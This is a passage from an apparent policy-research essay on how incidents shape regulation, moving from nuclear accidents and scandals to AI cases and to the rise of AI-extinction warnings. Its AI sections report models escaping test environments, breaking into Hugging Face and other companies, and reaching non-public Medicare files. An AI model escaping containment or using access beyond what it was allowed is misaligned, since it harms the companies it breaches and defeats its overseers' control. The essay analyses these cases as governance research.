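After 1970, neither scandals nor regulations predicted the other. Regulators may have become quicker to respond, but there were also very few years without scandals for comparison. Britain had only six between 1970 and 2015, and Japan had eight.

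### When the news reaches every country

Nuclear accidents resemble accidents with a new technology more than shootings or floods do, but there have been few, and the whole world hears about the worst. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a less famous one at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969. Csereklyei measured the capacity of the reactors each country started building each year. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, while Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no worldwide one.

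The size of the Chernobyl effect is uncertain. A 2013 working paper with an earlier version of the analysis estimates a coefficient of −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall of about 56% in the capacity that countries started building per year over the affected period. The paper instead states that countries would have started building 82% more without Chernobyl. The fall shrinks to about 42% when the analysis allows for a steady downward trend in construction. Both the 56% and 42% figures are doubtful. In at least half of the observations, a country started no reactors that year. Zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure, and adding a different amount would have changed the percentages.

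She also had to decide how long each accident's effect lasted. For each country, she tried all 30,504 combinations of durations and kept the one that fitted best. This makes the effects look more certain than they are, because some combination will fit well by luck. In her results for China, the Swiss accident appears to have held back reactor construction until 2004, which she considers unlikely.

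The more basic problem is that every country learned of Chernobyl within days, so there is no unaffected group. The study can only compare the years after 1986 with the years before, and anything else that changed at the same time could look like an effect of the accident. For example, oil prices collapsed in 1986, which made other ways of producing electricity cheaper. Csereklyei tested oil prices and found no significant effect on construction, but she could not test everything that changed in those years. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, an article in Scientific American, argues that the accident was one of several reasons for the industry's decline.

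In the model, Three Mile Island also accounts for the lack of new American reactors from 1979 to 2009. But orders had almost stopped before the accident, and no other country had the same combination of spare capacity, high interest rates and private utilities. The study measures reactor construction, which can stop because investors are nervous even if no government has changed a rule.

Csereklyei, whose data ended before Fukushima, expected that the accident might have a stronger and longer effect on nearby countries, but this does not seem to have happened. According to a report summarised by NucNet, an industry news service, the governments that changed policy as a direct result were mostly in Western Europe, while the accident had little effect on the long-term plans of China and South Korea. Csereklyei also found no relationship between how far a country's capital was from Chernobyl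 and how long the effect of that accident lasted there.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, also found that the growth of nuclear power slowed after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They then made comparisons within countries, where everyone heard the same news but some people had more reason to use it. In Britain, coal competed with nuclear power, and mining unions officially sponsored some members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy than other members, including those sponsored by other unions. They were no more likely to speak about other matters of public safety, so a general concern for safety probably does not explain the change.

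In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress rose after the accident. After the accident, but not before, members who received these donations were more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In a conference abstract on the same research, Wang, Makarin and Qian add that democracies had more news coverage of the disaster.

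These comparisons are good evidence that organised interests used the accident, but they do not show how much of the worldwide slowdown was due to lobbying. The finding supports Birkland's emphasis on the groups that take up an event, although some of the groups here stood to gain from a competitor's decline.

Makarin and colleagues write that American nuclear power grew rapidly despite Three Mile Island, which seems to contradict Csereklyei. They may be counting different things. Reactors begun in the 1970s were still opening in the 1980s, so the number of plants could rise for years after companies had stopped starting new ones.

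The response to Chernobyl may also have created dangers. Democracies built fewer new plants and kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants have more accidents. They also estimate that people worldwide have lost 318 million years of life to the extra air pollution from fossil fuels, though they warn against taking this number literally.

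### From familiar hazards to a new technology

None of these studies provides a percentage that applies directly to a new technology, because American states already had gun laws before the shootings and the countries with nuclear plants already had officials responsible for them. Without a regulator, there may be nobody to investigate an incident or draft a rule, and on Kingdon's account attention is likely to fade before anyone does either. But the industry would also have no existing rule to defend.

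Corporate scandals offer some indirect evidence. Before the 1930s, countries often had no strict, enforceable rules on financial reporting. Scandals did not predict new regulation up to 1945, but they did after the Second World War, perhaps because scandals lead to rules more easily once there is a regulator to write them. The change could also be because there were fewer democracies before the war, or because old newspapers are harder to search. Scandals predicted regulation in emerging markets but not in developed ones, where regulators are better established, which suggests that having a regulator does not make scandals more likely to lead to rules.

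Familiarity also matters, because people learn little from one more shooting or storm when these happen every year. If Slovic is right about what accidents signal, the first serious accident with a poorly understood technology could cause much more alarm and have a larger effect than the modest ones found in these studies. More alarm need not lead to stricter rules, though, as the gun laws show.

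Cryptocurrency is a closer parallel than guns or storms, because it is a recent technology whose regulation is still disputed. The exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Prospect's review of Culpepper and Lee's book on corporate scandals uses cryptocurrency as an example of a field in which political polarisation, disinformation and fragmented media have stopped scandals from bringing change. This is only one case, and it also has no obvious comparison.

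Researchers who study a new technology will also have few incidents to count, so they could miss even a large effect for years. Suppose a legislature has a 10% chance of passing a relevant law in a given year, and an incident raises this to 30%. After ten incidents, we would expect about three laws. But if incidents had no effect, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing three or more, so a cautious researcher could not rule out luck. With 30 incidents and nine laws, the chance of seeing at least that many laws by luck would be about one in 500.

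Until there are more incidents, comparisons within a country are probably more useful than comparisons between countries. A researcher could list the legislators who had sponsored bills on the technology before an incident and check whether they did more afterwards than their colleagues. The researcher could also compare bills on that technology with bills on a similar one that had no incident. The first comparison would miss any alarm that all legislators felt equally, and the second would fail if the alarm spread from one technology to the other, as it may have from beef to modified crops.

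## AI incidents and what followed them

AI has produced too few serious incidents to study with the methods that researchers apply to shootings and scandals. But most of these AI incidents have exact dates, so researchers can measure how long governments took to respond with binding action. The delay has ranged from eight days to more than a year and a half. It has depended less on how much harm an incident did than on whether an official already had the power to respond.

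### Self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The employee assigned to supervise the car had been watching a video on a phone. Uber stopped all its road tests, and eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Ducey had earlier welcomed Uber to Arizona as a place where it could avoid California's stricter rules.

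National rules took much longer. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, recommended that the federal road safety regulator require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars. The regulator instead ordered companies to report crashes, in June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, which had also been involved in fatal crashes, so the Tempe crash was at most one reason for it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set national rules and allowed many more self-driving cars on the roads. A similar bill was already stuck in the Senate when Herzberg died, and neither became law.

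On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

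California also acted against Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, when nobody had been hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several of its cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and also paused its driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country.

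These cases were relatively easy for regulators because the companies needed permission to operate, and an official could withdraw it without waiting for a new law. California's permit system dates from a 2012 law, passed before a self-driving car had killed anyone. That law allowed officials to respond to a death within weeks, and later to a near miss. But withdrawing a permit restrains only one company and doesn't change the rules for its competitors.

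### Chatbots, children and sexual images

Legislators had to write new laws where no official could withdraw permission for a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. The death became widely known that October, when his mother sued the company. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance.

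Two more events kept the subject in the news while the bill was pending. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that spring, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The next month several parents testified at a US Senate hearing, and its chairman then demanded documents from five companies (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, nearly 20 months after Setzer died but less than 12 months after his mother sued.

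SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children off many companion chatbots. He went further on 10 September 2026 by signing SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Members of Congress were still introducing bills on the subject that summer.

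Legislation on sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) took about as long. In October 2023 a student at a Texas high school used AI to make nude pictures of several classmates, including Elliston Berry, who was 14. Berry and her mother campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, about 19 months later. It made publishing such images a federal crime and gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request. Congress was building on state law. Several states already had laws against deepfakes, and nearly all had laws against sharing real sexual images without consent.

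The scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows how much faster governments can act with powers they already have. From late December 2025, users used Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, about two weeks after the practice became widespread, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both lifted their blocks within about a month, after promises from X. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under an existing law, and ministers promised to bring into force an offence that Parliament had created in 2025.

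On 13 January, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share the images. Senators had first introduced the bill in January 2024, within days of fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spreading online, and the Senate had passed it once before. The two incidents, two years apart, thus both helped the bill pass the Senate, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that it had got no further by August.

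### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), so the incident was also a near miss.

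Many people immediately called the incident a warning shot. Theo Bearman, who used to work on AI regulation for the British government, told Common Dreams it was a "quintessential warning shot". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described it to the BBC as an alarm signal for the industry, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that OpenAI adopted the phrase on 26 August. An OpenAI employee had told Booth anonymously that the incident looked like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

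Others thought this reading flattered the technology and excused the company. They included Klonick; Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to talk of "loss of human control"; and the security specialist Cris Thomas, who blamed the people who had set up the experiment. These critics did not deny that something had gone badly wrong, but they drew a different warning from it.

People also used the incident to support opposite policies. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it proved that AI safety requires giving everyone who defends computer systems broad access to AI. The chipmaker Nvidia made a similar case when it launched an alliance for open AI tools, and noted that Hugging Face had contained the attack with a freely available Chinese model. Senator Bernie Sanders cited escapes from test environments as a reason for companies to pause AI development. As Elmore would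 expect, most of them seem to have found support in the incident for a position they already held.

The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI chose to say so. Otherwise, the break-in at Hugging Face might have been blamed on an unidentified hacker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that the duty applies only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, and that lobbying had weakened it before the governor signed. No federal law requires such reports, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) notes.

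More disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* describes a similar announcement by Meta. Anthropic found its incidents, some of which dated back to April, by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so the cluster of reports that summer reflects more searching as well as more misbehaviour.

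### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI was slow to respond at first. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, calculate from the company's disclosures that it did not shut down the research models until 23 July and found a last active copy on 29 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). By the time it published a report on the incident later that month, it had halted a major training run, sealed off its test environments more tightly and widened its monitoring of how models reason (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

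Despite these measures, another research model gained limited access to the internet in September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The Associated Press reported that it also delayed the launch of its newest model. In November the company set out new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs with no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release.

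The new rules took about four months and address the failure that led to them more directly than anything a government had done by then. But OpenAI wrote them and can change them. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, they had no outside enforcement. No American agency could halt a laboratory's internal tests as the NRC can halt a nuclear plant. Another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, which gives OpenAI its own reasons to be careful and may keep the rules in place for as long as people remember the first break-in.

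### Letters, subpoenas and a pledge

The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). A group of House members wanted hearings and federal safeguards. When OpenAI answered on 31 August, the Office of Rep. Casar called the reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs.

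On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who had chaired the hearing on chatbots a year earlier, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent the company 16 questions and accused it of being "reckless" in continuing the tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent separate questions the same day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

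State attorneys general can do more than write letters. Fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop similar tests, and Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena under a state law against deceptive trade practices. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in California, Montana and Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to children.

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). The agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to a source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, but an official quoted by Mint said the incident had made the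 matter more urgent. This fits Birkland's view of focusing events almost exactly.

President Trump, who opposed new regulation, called AI executives to the White House on 29 September. They signed a voluntary pledge to put in place safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

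In June, another of OpenAI's agents had gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, although OpenAI said it had reached no personal health data. The government did not learn of this until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher measures. The delay in telling the government became a separate grievance, much as the Soviet silence after Chernobyl did.

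All these inquiries can uncover facts, and some could end in penalties. But they apply general laws on deception and unfair business practices, whose authors never considered the problem of containing a model. A company could be entirely truthful with its customers and still fail to contain one.

### What was already moving before July

Much of what people might credit to the break-in had started earlier. In April Anthropic had restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to hack software. By early May the White House was considering a system in which companies would need government clearance before releasing some models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Here a demonstration of ability, with no disaster, had reached the agenda of an administration that disliked regulation. The weeks that followed were busy:

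- On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that called for government review of some models before release. Participation was voluntary. On the same day OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes.
- On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and undergo an audit every six months, while freezing state laws on how companies build AI.
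- On 10 June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).
- In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to take them offline. It lifted the controls around the end of the month.
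- On 6 July Illinois enacted a law on the safety of the most capable AI systems.
- On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator for AI models.

The export controls were the federal government's strongest action against an advanced AI model that year, and they came before OpenAI's disclosure and without a public disaster. Amazon had raised concerns with the Treasury secretary, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), which also quotes the head of an AI safety research group calling the process "very ad hoc". This gives some support to Krueger's claim that governments will act on AI without a catastrophe if they think their own security is at stake. But the controls lasted only weeks and left no public standard for the next model. By the end of August, the White House had also reportedly finished the framework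 for the voluntary reviews and decided not to publish it.

The order of events is especially misleading for bills. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on testing AI models on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, so he must have had most of it ready. Two days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most capable models. That bill came out of the June draft, as Saxena (2026) shows in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, although the dates alone might suggest that Congress was reacting to the news.

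### What had become law by December 2026

In the four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. Eleven bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act still awaited a hearing in another committee. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that some senators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

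In July the House had also voted 216 to 212 to pass a defence bill that would set up a Pentagon system for reporting AI incidents. The system would cover the military but not the AI laboratories.

The incident may still have affected what the FRONTIER Act will require. The June draft used the same figures as the state laws to define a catastrophic risk, so reporting rules based on that definition would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. By 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand safety incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. She was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte. But the Democrats had won both chambers in November, which would have given her more freedom even without the break-in.

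Amodei joined the calls for a slowdown in September, and in November he published a fuller plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

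David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had made the same charge in August, arguing that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out smaller companies and freely available models (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). The concern is reasonable. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams that a certification process would demand. But a rule can favour a large company and also reduce a danger, so Amodei's motives do not settle whether his plan would work. Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection. Amodei had already asked in June for a power to block models, so the July incident was not what persuaded him.

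California did enact two AI laws after OpenAI's announcement, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. On 9 September, 50 days after the announcement, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

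The two laws prepare auditors but do not require the leading laboratories to let them in. On 18 September Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on whether the law should require laboratories to do so. The order also covered an emergency "kill switch" for the most capable models and a wider definition of incidents that companies must report. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 16 November as the deadline for recommendations. Two days after that deadline, the state announced its next steps on compulsory safety standards (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

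Newsom's order is the response most likely to have resulted from the break-in. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists among its reasons recent revelations about AI agents defeating security measures and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. But some of its ideas were old. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, notes that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It is the kind of waiting proposal that Kingdon described. The order binds state agencies, not AI companies, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide its future.

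### The four questions and AI

The table applies the four questions to the main AI cases. Each row gives one response, which was not always the only one.

| Incident and response | Time between them | Already under way? | Same risk? | Binding on whom? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe death; Arizona suspends Uber's tests | 8 days | No | Yes | Uber | Yes, Uber left the state |
| San Francisco dragging; California suspends Cruise | 22 days | No, but the power existed | Yes | Cruise | Yes, the business closed |
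| Setzer's death; SB 243 | Nearly 20 months | No | Yes | Chatbot operators | So far, and California has added to it |
| Texas school images; TAKE IT DOWN Act | About 19 months | Yes, in state laws | Yes | People who publish the images, and platforms | So far |
| Grok images; Indonesia's block | About 2 weeks | No, but the power existed | Yes | Grok | No |
| Hugging Face break-in; SB 813 and AB 1405 | 50 days | Yes, since early 2025 | Partly | Mainly auditors | Too early to tell |

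The response in the last row looks quick only because the bills were already nearly finished. No government in the United States has yet imposed a new duty on the laboratories that addresses what went wrong in July.

It is too early to conclude that the incident failed to bring about governance. Four and a half months is not long for a legislature. Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir deaths, even with a bill already before it, and SB 243 took nearly nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature. The elections also fell in the middle of the period.

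The Hugging Face break-in differed from the other incidents in the table in who was hurt. Setzer and Berry were children whose parents could speak to legislators, and the harm they suffered resembled what people already feared from social media. Hugging Face is a company, it contained the attack, and Nvidia reportedly agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion shortly afterwards. As Slovic would expect, the break-in caused alarm out of proportion to its damage, but legislators who want a committee to keep discussing the subject have no grieving family to call as a witness.

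If Downs is right, the institutions set up at the height of concern may matter more than the concern. The nuclear industry set up a new institute within a year of Three Mile Island. By December 2026, the main new body in Washington was a caucus of about two dozen House members that planned to assess AI failures quickly and inform Congress's response. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or inspect laboratories. The two-year period that Birkland usually uses to judge an event's effects runs until July 2028.

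## How warnings about AI gained respectable backers

In 2013 David Krueger started a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal, largely because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He wasn't sure how people would react, so at first he kept this fear to himself. Thirteen years later, the chief scientists of several AI companies were asking the US government for a way to slow their own industry down. Much of what happened in between was recorded in signed and dated statements, so the period is a good test of Alexander's respectability cascade.

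### What it cost to speak early

Yudkowsky and other writers on internet forums had argued since the early 2000s that machines smarter than people might escape human control. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls thinking that these arguments were pretty good, but that the subject was even more of a fringe interest than deep learning. He remembers it first coming up in Montreal over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after AI surpassed humans. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

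In 2014 more eminent people took up the subject. That April the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark published a warning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer. Most AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. They could not call Russell ignorant, because he had co-written the field's main textbook, but specialists in deep learning associated him with an older approach to AI.

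In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, thought worries about AI safety came from reading too much science fiction, and sent the research group an article criticising the letter. Krueger answered that he agreed more with "the alarmists", and the argument ran to 66 replies, 21 of them Krueger's and 11 Bengio's. Krueger also complained that the research agenda accompanying the letter lacked urgency, and guessed that its authors had toned it down to win wider support.

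At first, nearly everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. By about 2016, most colleagues were polite but uninterested. He later became a professor, so he met Alexander's condition that early speakers be "still basically standing". But this is one man's recollection, and people who left the field because of ridicule are less likely to have written memoirs about it.

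### The statements of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but none paused. Krueger (2023) recounts in *Facing AI extinction* that when a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, the press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter.

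In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he had changed his mind because he no longer thought general AI was decades away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

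The Center for AI Safety tried to get the effect of Yudkowsky's fire alarm without waiting for an event. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that the one-sentence statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called it a "coming out" and said many people in the field were privately worried.

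There is a small sign that the statement worked. Afterward, a reporter again asked the White House about everyone dying, in the same room as about two months earlier, and this time nobody laughed, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #14*. But between the two occasions Hinton had resigned and the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting, so the statement may deserve only part of the credit.

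### The summer and autumn of 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the next large statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI that automates AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

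The list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy made that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, but he said his company had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

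On 8 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of AI and said he hoped the industry would slow down, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The same day Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X his resignation from Anthropic after four months there. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 100 million views within days.

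Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). The next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and warned that "most people could die". Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

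Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in December.

### Did each speaker make way for the next?

Over the whole period, the order in which people warned about AI partly fits Alexander's account. Forum writers came first, then a philosopher, then the pioneers of deep learning, and finally large numbers of company employees. The main exception is Hawking, then one of the most famous scientists alive, who gave his warning nine years before Hinton left Google. The order fits better if standing is measured among AI researchers, where a physicist's fame counted for little. But choosing that measure after seeing the order makes the test much weaker.

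Company heads do not fit the cascade pattern well either. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement the day it came out, alongside Hinton. Musk had warned in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", when Bengio was still dismissing the idea. Some of these companies were founded by people who already worried about AI, so their leaders did not need many others to speak first and make the worry respectable.

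The view that AI might cause extinction gained respectable backers faster than the view that its development should slow down. In May 2023 three company heads signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, but none of them had signed the letter asking for a pause. One of them, Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later. More eminent people may sign a letter partly because they have to agree to less, and "Pacing the Frontier" does not mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks its writers said about as much as they could without losing important signatures, while Nate Soares called it "softpedaling". Krueger had made the same complaint about the 2015 agenda.

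Even the order of signing is unreliable evidence. Alexander himself noted in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Amodei's name was missing when he first saw the July letter and appeared later. He suggested that Amodei had waited to avoid pressuring his employees, or that the organisers had left his name off until publication. In either case, Amodei did not need his employees to speak first to make signing safe for him. Alexander expected the letter to influence staff mainly by making it common knowledge that support for a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved".

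Some people probably still felt at risk, as 267 of the first day's signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. By that evening, roughly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Employees may be bolder when their colleagues sign, but Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried before they joined.

The reasons people gave are more direct evidence. In September, later speakers did cite an earlier one. Hubinger's post begins by saying that Coxon is correct. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear in private, which Kuran would call preference falsification. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior employees generally worried more. If both are right, there was private concern that a cascade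 could bring into the open. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that a "preference cascade" had already begun and that Coxon turned it into an avalanche.

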